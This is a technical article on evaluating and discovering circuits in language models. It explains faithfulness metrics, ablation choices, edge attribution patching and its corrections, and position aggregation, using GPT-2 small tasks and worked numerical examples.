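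A logit difference also covers only two tokens, so a circuit could match it perfectly and still give most of the probability to a third. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) compares the whole distribution over next tokens, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. To get the score, it divides the circuit's divergence from the full model by the divergence with every edge cut, then subtracts the result from 1.

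A circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 0.89, while averaging the two prompts' ratios gives 1.38. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit. A few single prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can easily happen when the full model's difference is near zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

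### Two summaries over circuit sizes

Because a circuit's score depends on how many edges the threshold lets in, *MIB* tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big| 1 - f(C_k) \big|\, dk ,$$

where $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. They are the performance and distance measures in the earlier table.

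A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 has a larger logit difference than the full model (5 instead of 4 in the worked case). It adds more to CPR than a perfectly faithful circuit would, but for CMD it is as bad as a circuit at 0.8. Circuits often overshoot like this because they omit parts that work against the right answer, such as head 10.7. *MIB* suggests using CPR to find the parts that help with a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including what hurts.

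However, including the harmful parts doesn't reliably improve CMD. Suppose five edges have separate effects of 3, −2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 on the logit difference. These effects add up to 5, the gap between the empty circuit and the full model. The table shows faithfulness as we add the edges in two orders.

| Edges kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute effect first | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
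| Positive effects first | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The average distance from 1 is 0.38 in the first row and 0.22 in the second, so the order that leaves the harmful edge until last gets the better CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a limitation of the metric. This limitation also helps explain why Nikankin and colleagues reserved part of their circuits for positive edges when aiming for a low CMD.

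Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, clip faithfulness to between 0 and 1 before taking the area under the curve. Clipping stops overshooting from inflating CPR, but it also hides the overshooting. After clipping, CMD would equal 1 minus CPR.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. With the sizes and the trapezoidal rule that *MIB* uses, the circuit with half of all edges gets a weight of 0.4, while the five circuits with at most 2% of the edges get 0.034 together. A method whose circuits scored 0 at those five sizes and 1 at every larger size would have a CMD of 0.034. The greedy baseline got about the same CMD for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, although its curve may look very different. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, so the curve is far more informative than the area for their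 purpose.

### Four claims about a circuit

High faithfulness supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model carries replacement values. Sufficiency does not imply other claims that researchers often want to make, such as that removing the circuit impairs the behaviour, that the circuit overlaps with a known one, or that it contains every relevant part.

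To test how much removing a circuit harms performance, researchers ablate only the circuit and compare the result with ablating random edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports that cutting the circuit for the Mary and John task lowered median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98. Only 15% of the circuit's edges mattered when cut individually, so most of the harm came from cutting edges together.

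Khadka used a different control, keeping random circuits of the same size instead of removing them. For seven behaviours, the random circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00. This control is easy to beat, because a few hundred random edges out of 32,000 will rarely form many complete routes from input to output.

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" and either one is enough. A circuit containing only the first head can be faithful, yet if that head is ablated, the second still supplies the answer. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Llama model with three billion parameters. One set of heads preserved accuracy best in several languages when all other heads were set to zero, but removing it did much less harm than removing the circuit the researchers had found. They suggest that other heads may have done the same work,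 or that zeroing the rest may have removed heads that interfered.

High overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee faithfulness, although overlap is tempting to use as evidence because it is easy to compute. For the Mary and John task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching (EAP) that contained at least 90% of the components in the manually found circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%. The corresponding circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%.

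A single missing edge can cause such a failure. On a subject-verb agreement task, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit came to overlap more than a rival's with the circuit found by direct replacement experiments, but it was much less faithful. Hanna and colleagues think it lacked the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block, which an overlap count weights the same as any other edge.

They also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that comes from pairs whose circuits share nearly all or almost none of their nodes. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the one for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should be followed by "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58, measured as shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals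 task, while the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Node overlap can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

Low overlap is equally weak evidence that two circuits work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 75 circuits for a copying task, found in five models using groups of rare or common words. The circuits differed in structure, but edges specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

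Completeness, meaning that the circuit leaves out nothing relevant, is the hardest of the four to test. Wang and colleagues applied the same further ablations to the circuit and to the full model, because a complete circuit should keep behaving like the model. In the example with two copying heads, ablating the first stops the circuit from producing the answer but doesn't stop the model, which shows that the circuit is missing the second head. Hanna and colleagues object that the test takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which further ablations are sensible.

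GPT-2 small has such backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well rankings of heads pick them out on the Mary and John task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement values. A conditional ranking, which evaluates heads when others are already ablated, scored at least 0.94 with all four kinds of replacement. A method that tests edges one at a time will probably miss backups for the same reason.

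### How the ablation changes the verdict

In the running example, the merged edge from token 1 carries (0, 2) into a stream that ends up at (5, 3). Suppose the logit difference equals the stream's second entry, and this edge carries (0, 1.5) on average over similar prompts and (0, −1) on the counterfactual input. Replacing the edge's vector with zero lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, replacing it with the average lowers it to 2.5, and replacing it with the counterfactual value lowers it to 0. The edge therefore looks nearly dispensable when the average replaces its vector, but essential when the counterfactual value does.

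Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, which positions to ablate, whether to destroy or restore the original signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit. The original test inserted averages for whole heads and distinguished between token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. Counterfactual values gave lower scores than averages, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every position, instead of leaving intact those the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. Across the combinations,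 some scores were above 100% and some were below 0%, which means the wrong name had the higher logit.

The test that uses both edges and specific positions best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, but its median score was well over 100%, clearly different from the result they reported. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other.

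Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who specify a circuit by its edges should test it with edge ablations, and should respect token positions if the circuit specifies them. No single replacement value is right, however, because the choice helps define the task. Zeros are appropriate if the circuit should explain why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, but Wang and colleagues' averages are better if it should explain only which name, because they preserve the information that a name comes next.

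A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows more exactly how the circuit depends on the ablation method. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one edge supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every input, so replacing the edge's values with counterfactual ones preserves its information and the circuit doesn't need the edge, but replacing them with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit does need it. Conmy and colleagues had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the truth but searched with counterfactual values, and none of their three methods recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

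Counterfactual values can also make a circuit less complete. They can keep supplying whatever the two prompts have in common, so the circuit can omit the parts that compute it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that using averages instead led to much more complete circuits.

Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* tests its circuits with counterfactual values, but also tried averages on a task of completing Python function documentation. With averages, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. These results are consistent with sensitivity growing as more edges are ablated.

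That may be why different ablation methods sometimes give the same result when the intervention is small. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a selected group of heads returned the model to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value from a matching prompt. Keeping only a small circuit is a much larger intervention because it means ablating thousands of other edges.

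The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more than the value. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Miller and colleagues found the opposite effect, with edge tests giving higher scores. Additional edges can help the right answer or work against it, so neither test is always stricter.

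Researchers can also restore a signal rather than protect it, by running the counterfactual prompt and inserting the circuit's original values. The original information can then leave the circuit through edges outside it, so if the behaviour returns, those edges may be partly responsible.

### Comparing merged edges with single heads

These tests affect the choice between merging heads and keeping them separate. In the Mary and John graph, a circuit with 5% of the 1,260 merged edges has 63 edges. Each edge restores twelve per-head contributions, 756 in total, and any self edges also restore the residual connections. A circuit of 63 single-head edges would restore only 63 per-head contributions, so a fair comparison allows the single-head circuit 756 and treats the residual connections the same way in both circuits.

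At equal size, the best single-head circuit is at least as close to the full model as the best merged one, because any merged circuit is also a possible choice of 756 contributions. If a single-head method produces a worse circuit, the problem must be in its scores or its search. The merged graph is easier to read, though, so a comparison should report both counts.

When heads are kept separate, a circuit can also overshoot by including only some of the heads in an edge. Suppose the circuit keeps the self edge at position 2, which carries (5, 1), and only head 1's contribution from token 1, which is (2, 1). The stream becomes (7, 2) instead of (5, 3). If the logit difference were equal to the first entry and the empty circuit gave 0, faithfulness would be 7/5, or 1.4. Keeping or dropping the whole merged edge would give 1, because the two heads cancel in that entry. IFR scores head 2's contribution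 at zero, even though including it would prevent the overshoot.

*MIB* faces a similar problem when it compares circuits made of whole components, edges or single entries of a component's output. It converts them all into a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|} .$$

$N_u$ is the set of entries in component $u$'s output, and $N_C$ is the set of entries the circuit keeps. Each edge is weighted by the fraction of its source component's entries that the circuit keeps. For a component with 100 outgoing edges, keeping every edge and entry adds 100 to the count, keeping every edge but only a quarter of the entries adds 25, and keeping one edge with all entries adds 1. Dividing the count by the number of possible edges gives the percentage on the horizontal axis of the faithfulness curve.

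This means that including a whole component adds a lot to a circuit's size, which *MIB* gives as the likely reason that component-level circuits did poorly. It would also correct the mismatch in tests that keep all of a component's outgoing edges, because even the edges the search had rejected would count towards the circuit's size.

The benchmark has no token-position graphs, but its rule extends to them easily if each head counts as a twelfth of a merged edge. Then 756 single-head contributions are the same size as 63 merged edges. This size measures how much of the model a circuit keeps, but not how much those parts matter. If one head dominates an edge, keeping that head alone adds a twelfth of an edge to the circuit's size and may preserve nearly all of the edge's effect.

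## Scoring an edge by its effect on the output

IFR scores an edge by what it writes into the residual stream, so an edge can score highly for content that no later component reads. The alternative is to measure how much the output would change if the edge carried a different value. Activation patching measures this exactly by running the model once per edge, with the counterfactual value inserted on that edge alone. GPT-2 small's component graph has 32,491 edges, but gradients can estimate the effect of all of them from two forward runs and one backward pass.

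### A first-order estimate

Let $m$ be the logit difference and $x_v$ the input to a receiver $v$. That input is a sum, and one of its terms is the output $z_u$ of a sender $u$. Replacing what the edge carries with the counterfactual value $z'_u$ shifts the input by $z'_u - z_u$. If the shift is small, $m$ responds almost in a straight line:

$$m(x_v + z'_u - z_u) \approx m(x_v) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_{x_v} m .$$

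The gradient $\nabla_{x_v} m$ gives how fast $m$ changes with each entry of the receiver's input. The last term is the edge's score, which is the change in the sender's output times the gradient at the receiver's input.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this estimate mainly for components such as heads. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to every edge and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). A run on each prompt gives all the $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and the backward pass gives all the gradients, so scoring each edge then takes only one dot product. Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 when patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

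In the running example, the receiver is the stream at position 2 after the attention block, and the replacement is zero. If the logit difference equals the stream's second entry, the gradient is (0, 1). Zeroing either (2, 1) or (−2, 1) lowers the logit difference by 1, so the edge from token 1 supplies 2 of the 3 units, although IFR scores it 0.33 and the self edge 0.67. The estimate is exact here because the output is linear.

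### Signed and absolute sums over heads

Now suppose the logit difference equals the first entry. Along the edge from token 1, head 1 contributes +2 and head 2 contributes −2, so the signed sum is 0 and the sum of absolute values is 4.

The signed sum estimates the effect of removing the whole edge. Because a dot product is linear, adding before scoring gives the same result as adding after, so the difference in order that separates IFR from ALTI doesn't matter here. Zeroing the entire edge would indeed leave the first entry at 5. The signed sum is the right one for a graph of merged edges that is tested by ablating those edges.

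The absolute sum shows whether any head on the edge matters. As long as the linear estimate holds, the largest change from replacing some subset of the heads is between half the absolute sum and all of it. In the example it is exactly half, because replacing head 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 2 and replacing head 2 alone raises it by 2. The absolute sum is therefore a good first screen for a graph that keeps heads separate, where wrongly dropping an edge is worse than wrongly keeping one. However, it favors edges with many small effects. Twelve heads with effects of 0.1 in mixed directions have an absolute sum of 1.2, which outranks a single head with an effect of 1.

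Nanda points out that signed scores add up over the heads of one layer but not across layers. Suppose a head in layer 7 passes one unit to a head in layer 8, which copies it to the output. Zeroing either head costs one unit, so their scores total two, but zeroing both still costs only one. (Signed scores can also cancel over positions, which is a separate problem.)

### Value, key and query edges

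EAP's formula assumes that the sender and the receiver are at the same position. Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) to cover links between positions. PEAP splits each head's link from position $j$ to position $i$ into three edges. The value edge concerns what the head copies from $j$. The key and query edges concern how well the two positions match, and so how much attention $j$ gets.

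For each edge, PEAP recomputes the head's output at $i$ with one ingredient taken from the counterfactual run:

$$\text{value:}\quad z_i^* = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{q_i K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\,[v_1, \dots, v'_j, \dots, v_i]\; W_O$$

$$\text{key:}\quad z_i^* = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{q_i\,[k_1, \dots, k'_j, \dots, k_i]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\, V\, W_O$$

$$\text{query:}\quad z_i^* = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{[q_i k_1^\top, \dots, q'_i k_j^\top, \dots, q_i k_i^\top]}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\, V\, W_O$$

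Here $q_i$ is the head's query at position $i$, $K$ and $V$ stack its keys $k$ and values $v$ at all positions up to $i$, $d$ is the length of a query, and a prime marks a counterfactual value. The query edge uses the new query only for the match with position $j$. In all three cases the score is

$$(z_i^* - z_i)^\top\, \nabla_{z_i} m ,$$

with the gradient taken at the head's output. The softmax inside the head is therefore exact, and only the rest of the model is linearised.

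Of the three edges, only the value edge has a counterpart in IFR. Its change is $a_{i,j}(v'_j - v_j)W_O$, which is the change in the per-head contribution when the attention weight is held fixed. The other two edges change the attention weights, and since these sum to one, a worse match with one position increases the attention to all the others.

If a counterfactual key at token 1 shifts head 2's weights to 0.5 each, as in the earlier case, the head's output moves from (−2, 2) to (−1.25, 3.125). If the logit difference equals the second entry, the key edge from token 1 scores +1.125, because token 1 was drawing attention away from the more useful content at token 2. IFR scores head 2's link from token 1 at zero.

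The Mary and John task is a more extreme case. Hanna and colleagues build their counterfactual prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name. "Mary" comes earlier in the sentence and the model reads from left to right, so every key and value at "Mary" is identical in the two runs. The value and key edges from "Mary" to the last position must therefore score exactly zero. If a name mover attends less to "Mary" on the counterfactual prompt, the whole difference on that link comes from the query edge. IFR could still rank the link highly because it carries the name. Neither result is wrong, because replacement scores explain a contrast between two prompts, while IFR needs only one prompt and describes what moved on it.

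*Circuit Fingerprints* gives some evidence about real heads. The method recomputes each head's output under all eight ways of taking its query, key and value inputs from the original or the counterfactual prompt. It then calculates each input's Shapley value, which is its average effect over all orders of switching the inputs. Queries had most of the effect in name movers, and keys did in S-inhibition heads. The method measures effect by how well the head's output aligns with the difference between the two answers, so it leaves out indirect effects. Still, for both kinds of head, most of the measured difference between the prompts came from where the head attended, which a graph with frozen attention weights treats as fixed.

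### How far off the estimate is

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact patching on one task, completing Python function documentation in a model small enough to patch every edge. The fit was poor ($R^2$ = 0.27, slope 0.531). They took the slope to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but I doubt it does. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means the estimated and exact scores had almost the same spread, and the weak correlation alone would produce a slope near one half. Their other evidence is better. For a few edges with very large scores, they moved the edge's content gradually from its original to its counterfactual value. The effect levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the start overshot it.

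Surprisingly, EAP still recovered known circuits about as well as a search built on exact patching, or better. A rough score can be enough to separate a few important edges from thousands of irrelevant ones. Nanda recommends it as a way to find candidates with little compute before checking them with exact patching.

Nanda found the gradient estimate decent when replacing small pieces, such as a head's output, but bad when replacing large ones, such as the whole residual stream. In a token-position graph, the self edge carries nearly the whole stream, so its gradient score is probably the least reliable.

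The opposite error, underestimation, occurs where the output curve is flat. Let $y$ be the stream's second entry in the running example, currently 3, and suppose the logit difference is $6y - y^2$. The gradient is zero at $y = 3$, so every edge scores zero. Yet zeroing the edge from token 1 would lower $y$ to 1 and the logit difference from 9 to 5.

A popular measure of the output is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the unmodified model. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its gradient at that point is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore avoided it and used measures such as the logit difference.

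### Averaging the gradient

Hanna and colleagues fix flat gradients with a technique called integrated gradients, which samples the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings $x$ and $x'$ of the original and counterfactual prompts and averages the gradients over $n$ blends:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_v} m\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\Big) .$$

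The method scores all the edges at once using five blends, so in principle it takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the gradient of the divergence isn't zero at the blends.

Suppose the blends move $y$ from 0 to 3 in five equal steps. The gradient $6 - 2y$ is then 4.8, 3.6, 2.4, 1.2 and 0, which average 2.4. The edge from token 1 supplies 2 units of $y$, so its score is $-2 \times 2.4 = -4.8$, much closer to the true effect of −4 than EAP's score of 0.

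On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the gain in faithfulness ranged from nothing to very large:

- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, many of the heads it had selected had no incoming edges, and removing those heads left nothing at all.
- On naming a word's category, a version of EAP-IG based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, while EAP was about halfway there.
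- On matching capitals to countries, EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On the greater-than task, it led by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- On the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed 0.8.

So on the best-studied task of all, averaging the gradient didn't help, and the remaining error cost a good deal.

EAP-IG came closer than EAP to the exact patching ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. EAP reproduced the full ranking better, and EAP-IG's total error was not consistently lower, so better accuracy across all edges doesn't explain EAP-IG's gains elsewhere. EAP-IG's scores did correlate more strongly with exact patching on every task, always above 0.8. Most edges barely matter, so ranking the top 50 correctly is more important than ordering the other 32,000.

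### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's dot product but replaces the gradient using layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that passes credit for the output backwards through a network by fixed rules. Most of the rules treat some quantity as constant. The rule for layer normalisation holds the standard deviation fixed, as in IFR. Another rule replaces a feed-forward unit's curved response with a straight line from zero through its current value. In the example, that line has a slope of 9/3 = 3, so the flat spot disappears without any averaging.

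The RelP paper tests the method on 100 pairs of Mary and John prompts with the names swapped, in eight models from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. The rule the paper lists for attention holds the attention weights constant, which blocks all credit from flowing back through queries and keys. A head that acts only by changing where a later head attends, much as the S-inhibition heads do, would get no credit. That may explain the smaller improvement, though the paper doesn't isolate the cause. RelP scores whole components, so the correlation of 0.956 isn't evidence about edges.

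Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the expansion. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's output and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, the corrected estimate is

$$\delta^\top \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta .$$

A second backward pass computes $H\delta$ without building $H$. For large replacements, $\delta$ is split into several steps, and each step is corrected separately. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

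| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction works very well on two of the Mary and John rows. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, most of the error remains even after five steps, so curvature near the original value can't be its main cause.

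Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. The two contributions differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, which explains why purely local fixes help less than expected. The correction requires a separate second pass for each component, so they apply it only where the correction term is large relative to the original estimate. For example, head 4.11 in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect on the Mary and John task but 27th by the gradient estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

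In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that attribution patching's errors for many components have the same sign on any one prompt. They therefore patch a small representative sample exactly, take its median error, and shift every unmeasured estimate by that amount. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error for feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Shifting by the median error of the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks.

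Like RelP and the second-order correction, this method scores components one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of each component's separate effect don't guarantee a faithful circuit. The flat-gradient example, in which two edges together supply all 3 units of $y$, shows why. The table applies each method's formula to those two edges.

| Method | Edge from token 1 | Self edge | Sum of the two scores |
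|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, five blends | −4.8 | −2.4 | −7.2 |
| Straight line from zero (RelP's rule) | −6 | −3 | −9 |
| Second-order correction | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | −4 | −1 | −5 |

Zeroing both edges together lowers the logit difference by 9. The second-order correction gives the same result as exact patching, but both methods account for only 5 of those 9 units. RelP's rule accounts for all 9 but gives the wrong effect for each edge on its own.

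### Edges that back each other up or work only together

The missing 4 units are the joint effect of the pair. Zhang and Wang deliberately leave out such cross-terms because there is one for every pair of components, which would mean about 528 million for the edges of GPT-2 small.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gate by how the edges into one receiver combine. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if every edge is intact. In an OR gate, any one edge is enough. In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes its own share. Researchers can start from the original prompt and remove edges, or start from the counterfactual prompt and restore them.

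| Gate | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | −2 | −4 | +2 | +4 |
| AND | −4 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| OR | 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 |

All of these are exact effects. Ranking edges by single removals would drop both edges of the OR gate, and the circuit would lose all 4 units. Ranking by single restorations would do the same to the AND gate. EAP has the same problem with the OR gate as single removals, because its gradient comes from the original prompt. A search that removes edges one after another keeps one of the two OR edges, because the second becomes essential once the first is gone.

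An attention head acts somewhat like an AND gate because it multiplies an attention weight by a value vector. Suppose the counterfactual prompt changes both which token a name mover head attends to and the value vector at that token. If we restore only the query, the head copies the wrong content, and if we restore only the value, the right content gets little attention.

To test the idea, Chen, Zhu and colleagues built one circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small by removal and another of about the same size by restoration. They labelled edges found only by removal as AND, edges found only by restoration as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. Then they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much the output distribution changed. Removing one OR edge did little, but this was nearly guaranteed because edges were labelled OR only if the removal search hadn't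 found them. The results for the other two types are more informative. Removing a second AND edge added almost nothing to the damage from the first, while removing a second ADDER edge made it much worse.

The labels depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If the removal circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the restoration circuit is too small to include, and these look like AND edges.

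The edges a circuit needs also depend on its purpose. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while a complete account of the mechanism also needs all the backups. EAP-IG is a compromise here. If there are enough blends and they restore both edges of a pair at the same rate, the averaged gradient gives each edge a score of −2 in all three gates. EAP-IG then keeps backups that EAP would miss, but its scores no longer distinguish them from other edges. Scoring each edge once by removal and once by restoration would separate the simple cases in the table with about twice the computation of EAP. Larger mixtures of gates still require ablating several edges together.

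## Combining scores over positions and examples

Edge attribution patching gives a score to every edge at every token position of every prompt. Most automatic methods add these scores into one total per edge, so the circuit includes an edge at all positions or at none.

Merging positions can make a circuit much less specific, as the Mary and John task shows. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists the position where each of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads acts. The previous-token heads act at the word after the first "John", the induction and duplicate-token heads at the second "John", and the rest at the last token. A circuit that merged positions would keep the same heads at all fourteen tokens, giving 364 pairs of head and position instead of 26.

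Researchers merge positions mainly because prompts differ in length. The seventh token may be a verb in one prompt and a name in another, so averaging position by position would mix unrelated roles. Haklay and colleagues describe adding scores over positions as a common way to avoid this problem. Merging also keeps the graph small and readable. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for diffusion models, first builds a graph with separate positions and then merges them, because researchers usually want to know which feature takes part in a circuit rather than at which position.

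### Cancellation and overestimation

An edge can help the right answer at one position and hurt it at another. The scores then cancel when added, and the edge may drop out of the circuit. An edge can therefore have the largest effect at any single position but a lower total than another edge.

| Edge | At "Mary" | At the second "John" | At the last token | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
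| A | 0 | 6 | −5 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Overestimation occurs when an edge with a small effect at many positions outranks one with a large effect at a single position. Taking absolute values doesn't help because every score is already positive or zero.

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Sum | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
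| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Whether these count as errors depends on the graph. If the circuit must keep or drop an edge at every position, the signed sum is the right estimate, as it was for heads on a merged edge. Dropping A everywhere loses 1 unit, and dropping D loses 5. But if the circuit can keep an edge at a single position, the most valuable choices are A at the second "John" in one table and C at position 1 in the other. A merged circuit that includes C also includes four copies of it that do nothing.

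Cancellation can mislead even in a merged graph. The signed sum for A is only right if both effects still reach the output. If the −5 travels through a component that the circuit leaves out, only the 6 remains, and removing A harms the circuit far more than its score would imply.

*DifFRACT* acknowledges that its merged edges shrink when opposing effects cancel in the sum. It stores a map of where each feature is active, which recovers the positions but not the effects that cancelled.

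### How much the rankings change

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They started from the same EAP scores and ranked the edges by three rules:

- Add the absolute scores over all positions and examples.
- Add the signed scores over positions, take the absolute value for each example, then add over examples. Scores at different positions can cancel.
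- Take the largest absolute score at any position in each example, then add over examples. Many small scores can't outrank a large one.

They compared the absolute sum with each of the other rules. For the top 1%, 5% and 10% of edges, they measured the proportion of one rule's list that was missing from the other's. Because any ranking changes somewhat with the data, they also applied each rule to three subsets of the data and compared the resulting lists.

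| Comparison | Top edges | Difference between rules | Difference between data subsets | Rank correlation between rules | Rank correlation between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 0.760 | 0.985 |
| Cancellation | 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.831 | 0.991 |
| Cancellation | 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 0.877 | 0.992 |
| Overestimation | 1% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 0.772 | 0.984 |
| Overestimation | 5% | 14.6% | 2.1% | 0.811 | 0.993 |
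| Overestimation | 10% | 12.4% | 2.2% | 0.864 | 0.993 |

The usual component graph has 32,491 edges, so the top 1% is about 325 edges. A 17.1% difference means that about 56 of them change when scores can cancel, compared with about 13 when only the data change.

The rank correlation measures whether two rankings put the edges in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Swapping the top two edges changes the rank correlation but not the first measure, because the list still contains the same edges. The correlation of 0.985 between subsets shows that each rule gives a stable order, while the correlation of 0.760 shows that allowing cancellation changes that order considerably. Both measures show the most disagreement in the top 1%, which is where researchers look for small circuits.

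These results show that the rule matters, but only a faithfulness test can determine which ranking is better. The absolute sum also has a weakness, because it accumulates noise. An edge whose scores are randomly 0.1 or −0.1 at fourteen positions has an absolute sum of 1.4 and a signed sum near zero. Some of the 17.1% may therefore be noise that the signed rule correctly discards.

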